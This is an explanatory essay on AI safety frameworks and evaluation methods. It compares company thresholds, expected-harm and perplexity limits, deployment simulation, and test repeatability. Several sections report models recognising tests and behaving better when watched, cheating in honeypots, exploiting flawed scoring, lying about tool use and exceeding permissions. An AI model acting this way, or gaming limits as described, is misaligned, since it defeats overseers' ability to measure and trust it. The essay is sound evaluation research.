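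The group only advises. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and can decide without the group's participation. The power to accept remaining risk could work much like a waiver, though the framework has no clause by that name. The main check on this power is the board, which can reverse a decision.

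OpenAI also reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

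These conditions are better than an unstated willingness to follow the market. But "more protective than the rival" requires little if the rival has no safeguards. The main remaining constraint is then the judgement about overall risk, which OpenAI makes itself.

OpenAI reviews the framework at least once a year and decides on changes the same way it decides on releases: the advisory group makes a recommendation and leadership decides. In the 2025 revision, OpenAI moved persuasion risks from the framework to other company policies. Outsiders can at least see such a change because the company publishes its revisions.

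For Google and Anthropic, the clearest comparison is in cybersecurity, where Anterola and colleagues set the wording of the three frameworks side by side.

| | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Anthropic (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | High: the model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Critical: it can attack many hardened systems unaided | The model helps attackers enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | No cybersecurity threshold |
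| Compared with what | Not specified | A world without generative AI | Not applicable |
| How other companies matter | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without them | Google says its measures protect society only if others provide similar protection | Anthropic says overall risk depends on several developers |

OpenAI's threshold concerns what a model can do, while Google's concerns the harm likely to follow. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without triggering Google's threshold, for example by automating attacks that skilled criminals already carry out in large numbers without AI. They still think the two are close enough for a common minimum. OpenAI's Critical level has no counterpart at the other two companies.

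Anthropic's previous policy described cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but said that the threshold and the required safeguards weren't yet clear. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, dropped the category without settling either. Anthropic still runs cybersecurity evaluations, but under that policy no result commits it to adding safeguards, however good the test is.

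In February 2026, Anthropic also gave up its unilateral commitments to pause. In a passage that Anterola and colleagues quote, the company calls safety "a collective action problem" because the level of catastrophic risk depends on what several developers do. By that reasoning, a developer that stops alone may hand the lead to less careful competitors. Anterola and colleagues raise an opposing worry about thresholds in general, that when one company weakens its conditions, others come under pressure to match it.

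Both arguments favour common rules, but it is hard to say what a company should do until they exist. A unilateral pause commitment has the clear advantage that outsiders can see when the company breaks it. A commitment that depends on rivals can keep some of that advantage only if the company says in advance what the rivals would have to do and who would verify it.

### Turning capability into expected harm

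A common rule needs a common unit. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues propose expected harm, meaning the average yearly damage that a model would add. They begin with each route by which an attacker could cause damage:

expected harm = *N* × *P* × *h*,

where *N* is the number of attempts per year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the average harm from a success. They calculate this once with the AI system and once without it, take the difference, and add up the differences across all routes.

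Most attacks have several stages, all of which must succeed. The chance of success is therefore the product of the probabilities of completing each stage, given success in the earlier ones. An attack with five stages, each with an 80% chance of success, succeeds about 33% of the time. If AI raises the chance at each stage to 90%, the attack succeeds about 59% of the time. Modest improvements at each stage can compound into a large one overall, as can modest errors in the estimates.

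The paper then multiplies the added harm by a number for the release condition, which describes who can use the model and how. Access through a public interface counts as 1. Access for vetted customers only counts as less than 1, because fewer attackers can use the model. Releasing the model's weights, the numbers that define it, can count as more than 1, because anyone can then copy the model and remove its safety training.

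In a hypothetical case, criminals attempt one kind of fraud 1,000 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million, so the expected harm is $20 million a year. With a new model, they make 1,500 attempts and 3% succeed, which raises the expected harm by $25 million to $45 million. If vetted access multiplies the added harm by 0.2 and open weights multiply it by 3, the added harm is $5 million with vetted access and $75 million with open weights. A company that limits added harm to $10 million could offer this model to vetted customers but could not release its weights openly.

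This improves on a threshold based on capability alone, because a developer can respond to a dangerous result by restricting access. It also makes disagreements easier to locate. Experts may mean different things when they dispute whether a model is "High", but they know what evidence they need when they dispute whether a multiplier should be 0.2 or 0.5.

The numbers are much weaker than the method. Anterola and colleagues describe all their parameter values, including the attack volumes, success probabilities and release multipliers, as "author-calibrated priors for illustration". The firmest input is the total cost of cybercrime, which they estimate at about $500 billion a year, but even that estimate has a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They treat the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound.

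Evidence about capability comes from a simulated company network that an AI agent attacks in 32 steps. The paper calls it the best public stand-in for real operations, but real targets have defenders and differ from one another. The release multipliers have the least support, and the estimated harm is directly proportional to them. If the multiplier for vetted access should be 0.4 instead of 0.2, the estimated harm doubles. A regulator could reasonably adopt the procedure now, but adopting the paper's current values as a legal limit would be a mistake.

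Anterola and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about biological weapons. They found too little evidence to support any number, and they use the method to identify what is missing. For AI systems that automate AI research, they abandon expected harm altogether because faster research has no single path to damage. They propose instead to measure the rate of AI progress, establish its normal trend, and check whether a new model departs from it. One part of OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement already works this way. A model meets it by causing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months.

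### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

Any such rule needs a measure of progress that works across companies. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed one on 22 November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Models read text in fragments called tokens. For a text of *n* tokens, if *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then

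perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1, so lower is better. Researchers often report the logarithm of this number, which they call the loss. They usually measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict a very large body of text.

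OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. A rule about the pace of progress should detect a change that sharp. However, OpenAI acknowledges that the sample is small, and it comes from one company's code.

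Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until people can better understand and monitor AI systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they propose requiring a developer to show adequate safeguards before it passes each limit. They don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rule. The proposal therefore has an indicator and outlines an action, but it doesn't yet set a threshold or make anyone responsible.

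Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, for instance in forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, and pointed out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems, write code and behave as assistants.

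OpenAI's models show how much a limit on loss could miss. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. The blogger thezvi (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, also differ little in perplexity. A perplexity limit set a little beyond GPT-4 would have let through nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time.

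A limit could also change how companies train models. Lorica cites Anthropic's point that developers would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Developers could also use the waiting time to find better training methods.

Companies might also game a perplexity limit, since each would want its model to look worse than it is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a developer training a very capable model never to produce the letter Z. The first Z in the test text would then have a probability of zero, making the model's perplexity infinite. An auditor would notice that at once, but would find it harder to rule on a company that changed how it splits text into tokens or trained its model to predict several tokens at a time, since either change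 might have an honest purpose.

Larsen and colleagues also worry about overhang, the build-up of improvements that a company has discovered but is not yet allowed to use. If the limit were lifted or broken, progress could catch up very quickly. They think later training alone might turn existing models into superhuman AI researchers. Even so, they conclude that the proposal would do more good than harm if a reasonable third party judged compliance. A temporary delay would still help, and companies could amend an imperfect standard as they learned how people got round it.

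Pachocki had already conceded some of this. He listed advances outside pretraining and the difficulty of comparing companies among the problems with the idea. Larsen and colleagues think the comparison problem is fairly easy to solve, because a third party could build one test set for everyone. The missing capabilities are a more serious problem.

Perplexity therefore seems more useful for warning of danger than for certifying safety. A sudden fall in loss is a good reason to require more testing and stronger safeguards before training continues. But a model that stays above the limit could still have become dangerous through reinforcement learning, so a company shouldn't treat compliance as evidence of safety. Perplexity is also irrelevant to the account agent's gate, since a model can predict text very well and still issue an unrequested refund.

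### Fixed numbers and expert judgement

The main argument for fixed numbers is that a number set months before a launch gives people who want to ship less room to explain away a bad result. Outsiders can also check it. Larsen and colleagues make this argument for perplexity, which they consider flawed but harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because it is a concrete measurement.

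Judgement is necessary because a precise number can measure the wrong thing. Astra's refusals pulled its biology score below OpenAI's mark, and a person had to recognise that the refusals were the cause. Fixed numbers also go out of date as models change. For rare catastrophes, there may be no defensible number, as Anterola and colleagues found with biological weapons.

OpenAI combines the two by setting indicative scores beforehand and then letting its advisory group weigh all the evidence. This discretion protects the public when experts use it to overrule a good score because the test was too easy. But the threshold is no longer binding if they may overrule a bad score because they have come to trust the model.

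The account agent's company can separate these two powers because it is testing for a behaviour it can count. The chief risk officer may stop a version that passes, for example after an auditor reports that it talks customers into granting wider permissions, but may not release one that fails. This will sometimes hold back a safe agent that failed by chance, and the engineers will complain with some justification. They can fix the number of extra runs in advance and count them together with the old ones, using a bound that allows for the second look at the data. If they think 1% is the wrong limit, they can ask the board to change it for the next version.

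## Checking that the test predicts behaviour in use

The account agent's rule now defines a violation and requires a cautious estimate of the rate, but the company could still comply with it using a test that measures the wrong thing. Suppose the engineers ask the agent 300 questions such as "May you refund a customer who hasn't asked for a refund?" The agent answers them all correctly, and does so again the next day, so it appears to pass.

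The model's answers show only that it knows the rule, but the company needs to know whether the model obeys the rule when breaking it would finish the task. A test is valid to the degree that it measures what people use it to judge, and it can give the same result every time without being valid.

A better test would measure what the agent does. In one case, a customer writes that she has paid twice, once from her own account and once from her husband's, and asks the agent to sort it out. The agent has permission for her account only, so it can't finish the job without opening his. The engineers check the access log to see whether it did, and run a matched case in which both payments came from her own account. If the agent opens the husband's record in the first case but stays within its permission in the second, the pressure to finish probably caused the violation.

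The violation rate a test measures also depends on its mix of cases. Suppose 5% of real requests create this kind of pressure, and the agent breaks the rule in 10% of those and never otherwise, so its violation rate in use is 0.5%. A test made up entirely of such requests would give a rate of 10%, and a test without any would give zero. The company needs the difficult cases to find the fault and a realistic mix to estimate how often customers will encounter it.

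Tests can also miss violations by judging each action separately. If refunds above £100 need approval, an agent that issues ten £50 refunds defeats the purpose of the limit, even though each refund is within it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for long-running tasks failed during limited internal use in ways the company's pre-release tests hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

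### When a low score is evidence of safety

If a model builds a working cyberattack in a test, it has that ability, but if it fails, either it lacks the ability or the testers didn't draw it out. Drawing out a model's full ability, called elicitation, means removing its tendency to refuse, giving it good tools and enough time, and trying many prompts. The harness alone can make a large difference, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. The number of attempts can too, since a model that succeeds 5% of the time has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts.

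A low score on a test for a dangerous ability is more reassuring if the testers were likely to find that ability. Suppose experts estimate a 20% chance that a model has the ability, and suppose models without it always score low. If the testers would bring out the ability in half of the models that have it, a low score reduces the chance from 20% to about 11%. If they would bring it out in 95%, the chance falls to about 1.2%. A developer could estimate its testers' success rate by giving them a model trained to hide a known ability.

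Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, want regulators to make developers state and defend such assumptions, including that elicitation was adequate, that the developer has considered all the serious ways a model could cause harm, and that the test tasks are good stand-ins for the real ones. They think developers can't yet justify many of these assumptions well. They want regulation to halt development if a test reveals unacceptable danger or if the developer fails to justify its assumptions adequately.

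The demand to declare assumptions is easy to accept, since it takes little work and gives critics specific claims to challenge. The halting rule is more contentious. The best argument for it is that a developer would otherwise benefit from poor testing, because the less effort its testers make, the lower the model scores and the sooner the company can proceed.

The word "adequately" is hard to apply. Nobody can prove that a list of possible harms is complete, so a strict regulator would stop every developer indefinitely, while a lenient one might accept a page of boilerplate. Srivastava and Sah's principle that evidence must be better where an error would do more harm suggests a standard between these extremes, but it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough.

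The proposal seems more workable if developers must also name a finding that would disprove each assumption, and then look for it. For example, the account agent's company might assume that its made-up customers are representative of real ones. It could check this by replaying real requests in the copied system and comparing the violation rate with the rate on made-up requests. A fivefold difference would disprove the assumption.

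### When the model recognises the test

A further assumption is that a model behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen of Apollo Research and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI study models that reason about how people oversee or score them, which they call metagaming. They report that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. They also worry that future models could use this awareness to fake good behaviour during training or get round oversight inside a company.

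Models can usually recognise a test easily. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own work as real use or tests in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of transcripts in each of six groups of conventional tests. The format often revealed that a transcript was a test, for example when a prompt looked like an exam question.

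A model that can identify a test when asked may not do so while working on a task. In a suite of tests for scheming (covertly working against the people in charge), GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned an alignment test in 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. The 26.8% average is misleading because one test supplied about 6,000 of the suite's 10,000 runs and nearly all the mentions, while several others had none.

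How much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test matters more than how often it suspects one. Researchers have tried to measure this change in Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, by suppressing features, which are patterns of internal activity associated with particular concepts. According to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, suppressing a feature for fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests less and misbehave more. Some of its good behaviour in tests therefore seems to have depended on suspecting that the situation wasn't real.

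In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. They compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests with how they handled comparable decisions in real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but giving it a correct or an incorrect account of what the test measured shifted its performance substantially, in opposite directions. The gap was largest in the models that most often misstated the test's objective in their reasoning.

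Anthropic's newer models may react differently. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Claude Fable 5.2 in a honeypot, a task with a planted opportunity to cheat. Telling the model in one added sentence that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the share of runs with cheating from 34% to 7%. The same sentence made little difference for Fable 5.1 (57% to 53%). peralice calls the work very tentative and chose the sentence because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier work. The sentence also partly discloses what the benchmark measures, so the result may fit Hsu and Arnesen's finding better than it first appears to.

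Test awareness can make a model look safer or less safe than it is, so a company has to measure the effect for each model rather than add a fixed margin to every score. The account agent's engineers could run the same cases with no notice, with a notice saying only that this is a test, and with a correct or incorrect statement of the test's purpose. If the violation rate moves from 0.5% to 3% between these versions of the test, 0.5% is a poor forecast of the rate in use.

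Developers don't always report such an effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic judged that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of its automated audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. The objection seems fair, because the 43% could reflect many trivial choices or many bad actions avoided only because the model thought it was being tested.

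### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has a way to test a model without writing recognisable tests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), published in June, summarises the method, and Williams and colleagues give the details:

1. Engineers take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a user's message.
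2. The candidate model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. A grading model checks each reply for each known kind. The share of bad replies is the forecast for the candidate.
5. After release, the engineers apply the same graders to real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

OpenAI tried this on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content, lying about tools and claiming to have finished work that the model hadn't done. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% of real conversations it labelled that way.

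Simulation was right 92% of the time about whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common, compared with 54% for an older method called Challenging Prompts. That method uses real prompts that have previously led models to misbehave. It is a reasonable baseline because OpenAI relies on it for system cards and launch decisions.

Williams and colleagues compared the two methods on nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases, which gives 27 cases. The headline percentages cover only the 13 cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation was right in 12 of these and Challenging Prompts in 7. Over all 27 cases, simulation was right in 20 (74%) and Challenging Prompts in 16 (59%).

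The methods differed in only five of the 13 cases, and simulation was right in all five. Three of the five concerned extremist content. The older method's challenging prompts had produced no extremist replies from any model, so it predicted no change, which the paper counts as a miss. Without those three cases, simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the older method in 7. Failing to predict a rise in extremist content is a real weakness in a test, but 13 cases are too few to show that simulation would keep so large a lead.

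OpenAI reports that the forecast rates were off by a median factor of 1.5, so a forecast of 10 bad replies per 100,000 would typically mean a real rate of about 7 or 15. The paper's 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 have almost the same median error. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, so they were off by a factor of 21.

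In the GPT-5.4 results, the nine largest errors were all underestimates. Underestimates are the dangerous kind of error for a release gate because they make a false pass more likely.

Williams and colleagues also compared simulation with the simplest forecast, that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. This table shows how often simulation was closer than this forecast to GPT-5.4's real rates of misbehaviour.

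| Simulation closer than | Rate changed by at least 1.5 times | Rate changed by less |
|---|---|---|
| Challenging Prompts | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 |
| The previous model's rate | 8 of 11 | 3 of 9 |

Overall, simulation did not predict rates better than assuming they would stay the same (*p* = 0.66, where a value below 0.05 conventionally counts as evidence of an advantage). It did better when rates changed a lot, the cases that matter most. But nobody knows before release which rates will change a lot, so a developer can't use simulation for those and last month's figures for the rest.

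Williams and colleagues registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The published comparison uses the April forecasts; with the March ones, simulation showed no statistically significant advantage over either alternative. The advantage over Challenging Prompts in the final analysis (*p* = 0.047) is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the team corrected an error in that method's estimates after seeing the outcomes. To its credit, the team discloses all this, and the corrections made its own method look worse.

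They also traced the source of the errors by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Any difference from its real behaviour then had to come from the simulation, rather than from a change in what users asked. Flaws in the simulation accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI has since fixed a mismatch in how it generated the replies, which it suspects was the main cause.

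The audit for unlisted misbehaviour has less evidence behind it. The evidence covers one fairly common behaviour, calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. The team found in hindsight that its audit would have caught this behaviour before release.

The account agent's company could use the method, since violations near 1% are common enough to appear in a modest sample, but it would have to allow for error. If a forecast of 0.8% is off by a factor of 1.5, the typical error, the real rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.2%. To allow for an error of that size, the company would need a forecast below about 0.67%, and half of OpenAI's errors were larger.

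### Public conversations, tools and rare failures

Outsiders can't normally replay private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 shared with the users' consent. They replayed 100,000 of these with each of three models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent data. The WildChat replays correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outside auditor could use these results to decide what to investigate, but they are too weak to support a release decision.

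Auditors usually can't see a model's private reasoning. When the graders worked without it, the average WildChat error for misaligned behaviour, such as lying about tools, rose from 2.5 times to 3.1 times, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that depend on files and services that have changed since the original session. Engineers often can't rebuild that state, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm they are trying to predict. OpenAI therefore has another language model imitate the tools.

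The team tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave the imitator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judging model then had to pick the real continuation from a pair, one real and one simulated. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the imitator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them. Random guessing would give 50%.

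Simulated sessions can look real to a judge and still contain more or less misbehaviour than real ones. OpenAI checked for this by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own coding sessions, and the misbehaviour rates matched the real ones "just about, within error bars". This is encouraging, but forecasting a new model's behaviour is harder, because the model may take a different path and call tools that the original session never used. The 92% result doesn't show whether such forecasts are accurate, because it comes from ChatGPT conversations and concerns disallowed content rather than actions.

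This problem is easier for the account agent because the company owns the agent's tools. The engineers can restore a copy of the database to its state just before each request, rather than have a model invent the account system's responses. They will still lack realistic conversations for testing the first release. They could use old chats with human staff, but customers may ask a program for different things or try harder to trick it.

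Simulation can't replace a deliberate search for rare disasters. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure happens once in ten million conversations, a sample of one million has about a 10% chance of including one.

For this reason OpenAI uses several methods together. In its December 2026 account of how it measures alignment, OpenAI uses static tests for known risks and discusses evaluation awareness under that heading. It groups deployment simulation with monitoring during training and internal use, and treats adversarial auditing as a separate stress test.

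The evidence above suggests that each method can miss failures. Static tests cover only failures that someone has thought of, and models often recognise that they are being tested. Monitoring can catch unexpected failures, but only after they have happened, and it often relies on the model's written reasoning. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions. An adversarial auditor can show that a failure is possible without showing how often it will occur, and an auditor who finds nothing may not have looked long enough.

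OpenAI has also agreed to let outsiders examine its static tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from November 2026, describes a six-week project in which Transluce's researchers will work at OpenAI and assess how well the company's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming how a task is scored).

### Retraining and fresh tasks

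When the account agent fails, the engineers will train it on the cases it got wrong and run the test again. Suppose it broke the rule in 12 of 1,000 cases, and after retraining it breaks it in none. It may have learned to respect permissions, or it may have learned only those 12 cases or how to recognise the made-up customers. The old test can't show which, because the engineers trained the agent to pass it.

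Evidence from Claude Sonnet 4.5 makes this worry plausible. The features that researchers suppressed had become stronger during alignment training, so training that improved the model's behaviour had apparently also made it more sensitive to artificial situations.

peralice found a similar pattern in Fable 5.2. It cheated in about 10% of runs across a set of honeypots, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, and hardly ever in most of them. But on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had a genuine flaw, it took advantage of the flaw. peralice's tentative view is that Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5 does, and has improved mainly at leaving recognisable traps alone. Nothing in the post shows that Anthropic trained the model on such traps, but training of that kind could produce the same result.

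Retraining may still work, and watching the agent in real use is the most direct way to find out. After its long-running model failed, OpenAI worked on the model's alignment but also added monitoring and restored only limited access.

Before release, the company can get closest to such a check by testing the account agent on fresh tasks. These should be written by people who haven't seen the training cases, and should differ from those cases in more than names and amounts. The engineers could train the agent on unauthorised refunds and then test it on unauthorised address changes and record searches. If violations fall only for refunds, the agent hasn't learned the general rule. Replaying requests from real customers would help show whether the agent had only learned to spot invented ones.

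Once the engineers have studied the failures on new tasks and trained the agent on them, those tasks count as old, and the next version needs a new set. The company should keep the old tasks to catch faults that return, but base its release decision on the new ones. If the retrained agent passes all 1,000 old tasks but breaks the rule in 9 of 1,000 new ones, the upper confidence bound on its violation rate is about 1.6%, so it fails.

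## Repeatability and sample size

If the engineers gave the retrained agent the same 1,000 new tasks the next day, it might break the rule in 4 of them instead of 9, although nobody had changed anything. The upper confidence bound on its violation rate would fall from about 1.6% to about 0.9%, and the agent would pass. Before a company bases a release decision on such a test, it needs to know how much the result can vary by chance. Repeatability means that the same team gets similar results when it reruns the same test on the same system. Reproducibility is harder because a different team must get similar results by working from the test's documentation.

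Agents' scores vary considerably by chance. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two harnesses on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, repeating each setup ten times. The gap between the best and worst of the ten runs was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the setup. Many papers report improvements of 2 or 3 points from one run of each system, so some of those improvements may be due to chance.

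Scores on a single task can vary much more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another. A Doubao model scored 0.10 in all three runs, which looks more like a fixed weakness than bad luck.

### What makes two runs differ

| Source of variation | How to detect it | What to fix or average over |
|---|---|---|
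| Sampled outputs | Run the same task many times in the same setup | Keep the settings customers will get, and average over runs |
| Hardware and batching | Turn off random sampling and repeat on other machines and at other times | Fix the hardware and number format, or spread runs over several days |
| Prompt format | Change spacing or wording but not the meaning | Fix the product's own template, and vary the customers' wording |
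| Leftover state | Run the tasks in a different order and compare results | Restore a clean copy of the environment before every run |
| Tool failures | Count crashes and timeouts separately from violations | Give tools enough memory and time, and replace crashed runs by a rule written beforehand |
| Graders | Grade the same logs twice, and plant known violations | Let a program grade where it can, and check other graders against people |

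A language model usually picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. At temperature zero, it always takes the most probable token. Bjarnason and colleagues found at least as much variation at zero as at the normal settings, so using zero did not make their tests more repeatable. In one pair of runs at zero, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens. Then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check", and only the second solved the task.

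Temperature zero can also change what the test measures. One model, DeepSWE-preview, solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. The account agent's engineers should therefore test it at the temperature it will use with customers.

Outputs still vary at temperature zero, partly because computers round numbers. Adding the same three numbers in a different order can therefore give a slightly different total. When two tokens are almost equally probable, rounding determines which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may differ.

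*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in four small models at temperature zero, across 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size (the number of requests a machine processes together). With BF16, a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 points across the combinations. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, it was about 1 point. The competition has only 30 problems, so each changed answer moves the score by more than 3 points. With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation almost disappeared on both.

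A company that rents its model from a provider can't choose the batch size. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, as quoted by Willison (2025), concludes that providers' outputs vary mainly because the load on their servers, and with it the batch size, keeps changing. A forum summary with the same title reports that 1,000 identical prompts produced 80 different answers. After the researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 answers were the same.

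Fixes that take less compute only partly solve the problem. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) recalculated a model's last step in 32-bit arithmetic whenever the two most likely tokens had close scores. On one type of chip, this raised exact agreement between two 16-bit formats by 22 to 36 points, but the benefit disappeared at batch sizes of 8 or more. The account agent's company would do better to spread its runs over several days than to pursue identical outputs.

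The prompt's format matters even when its meaning doesn't change. El Filali and Bedar report that token spacing, or how the start-of-text marker is handled, can greatly change some models' performance, though they don't say by how much. The engineers can fix the agent's own template, but customers will phrase the same request in many ways, so the test should include varied phrasings.

State left over from an earlier test run can hide a violation as well as cause one. If the earlier run already refunded a customer, the agent may decline to issue the same refund again, and the test won't reveal that the agent would otherwise have issued it without permission.

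Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measures how computing resources affect coding benchmark results. Anthropic ran one Claude model on the same Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks with six allowances of memory and processing power. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks under the strictest allowance to 0.5% with no limit, and the score rose by 6 points.

As the resource limit rose to three times the benchmark's recommendation, errors fell to 2.1%, but the score changed only within the noise because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, the test became easier because the agent could use methods that needed more resources. Anthropic recommends a limit high enough to prevent accidental crashes but too low to raise the score. Terminal-Bench followed this method for version 4.0 and reports fewer timeouts and errors.

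The effect of extra memory on scores depends on the tasks. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised scores by only 1.54 points. Anthropic also noticed that scores fluctuated with the time of day, though it hasn't measured by how much.

For the account agent, the main danger is counting a crashed run as a clean one. Suppose 299 runs show no violations, but 17 of them crashed before the agent could act. Only 282 runs count, and the bound is 1.06%, so the agent hasn't passed. But the engineers shouldn't remove every tool failure. If the refund tool times out after it has paid, the agent may pay again. Real customers will run into that too, so the test should include a few planned timeouts.

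### Grader errors near a 1% limit

A program can grade most of the account agent's runs by comparing the logs with the permission on file. Some runs need judgement, for example about whether "do whatever you have to" authorises a refund. The company could give these to human graders or to a second language model with written criteria. El Filali and Bedar warn that a model grader's biases carry over into its results.

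Small grading errors matter a great deal when the limit is 1%. If the true violation rate is *v*, the grader catches a share *s* of violations, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of clean runs, then on average

measured rate = *v* × *s* + (1 − *v*) × *f*.

If an agent's true violation rate is 1.2% and the grader misses a fifth of the violations, the measured rate is 0.96%. If the agent commits no violations but the grader wrongly flags 1% of clean runs, the measured rate is 1%. Every flagged run therefore deserves human review, though this corrects only the false alarms.

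The usual way to find violations that a model grader misses is to check its grades against human judgements on a representative sample. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends this check. The network's ten members include the US, the UK and the EU. The check works for common outcomes, but if violations occur in 1% of runs, a representative sample of 200 runs would contain only about two, too few to estimate how many the grader misses. The company should also plant violations. If the grader catches all 100 of 100 planted violations, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 3%, provided the planted cases are as hard to spot as real ones.

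The International Network also suggests using several graders and measuring how far they agree. Raw agreement can mislead here, because two graders who each flag 1% of runs at random will agree on 98% of them. A statistic called Cohen's kappa removes this chance agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

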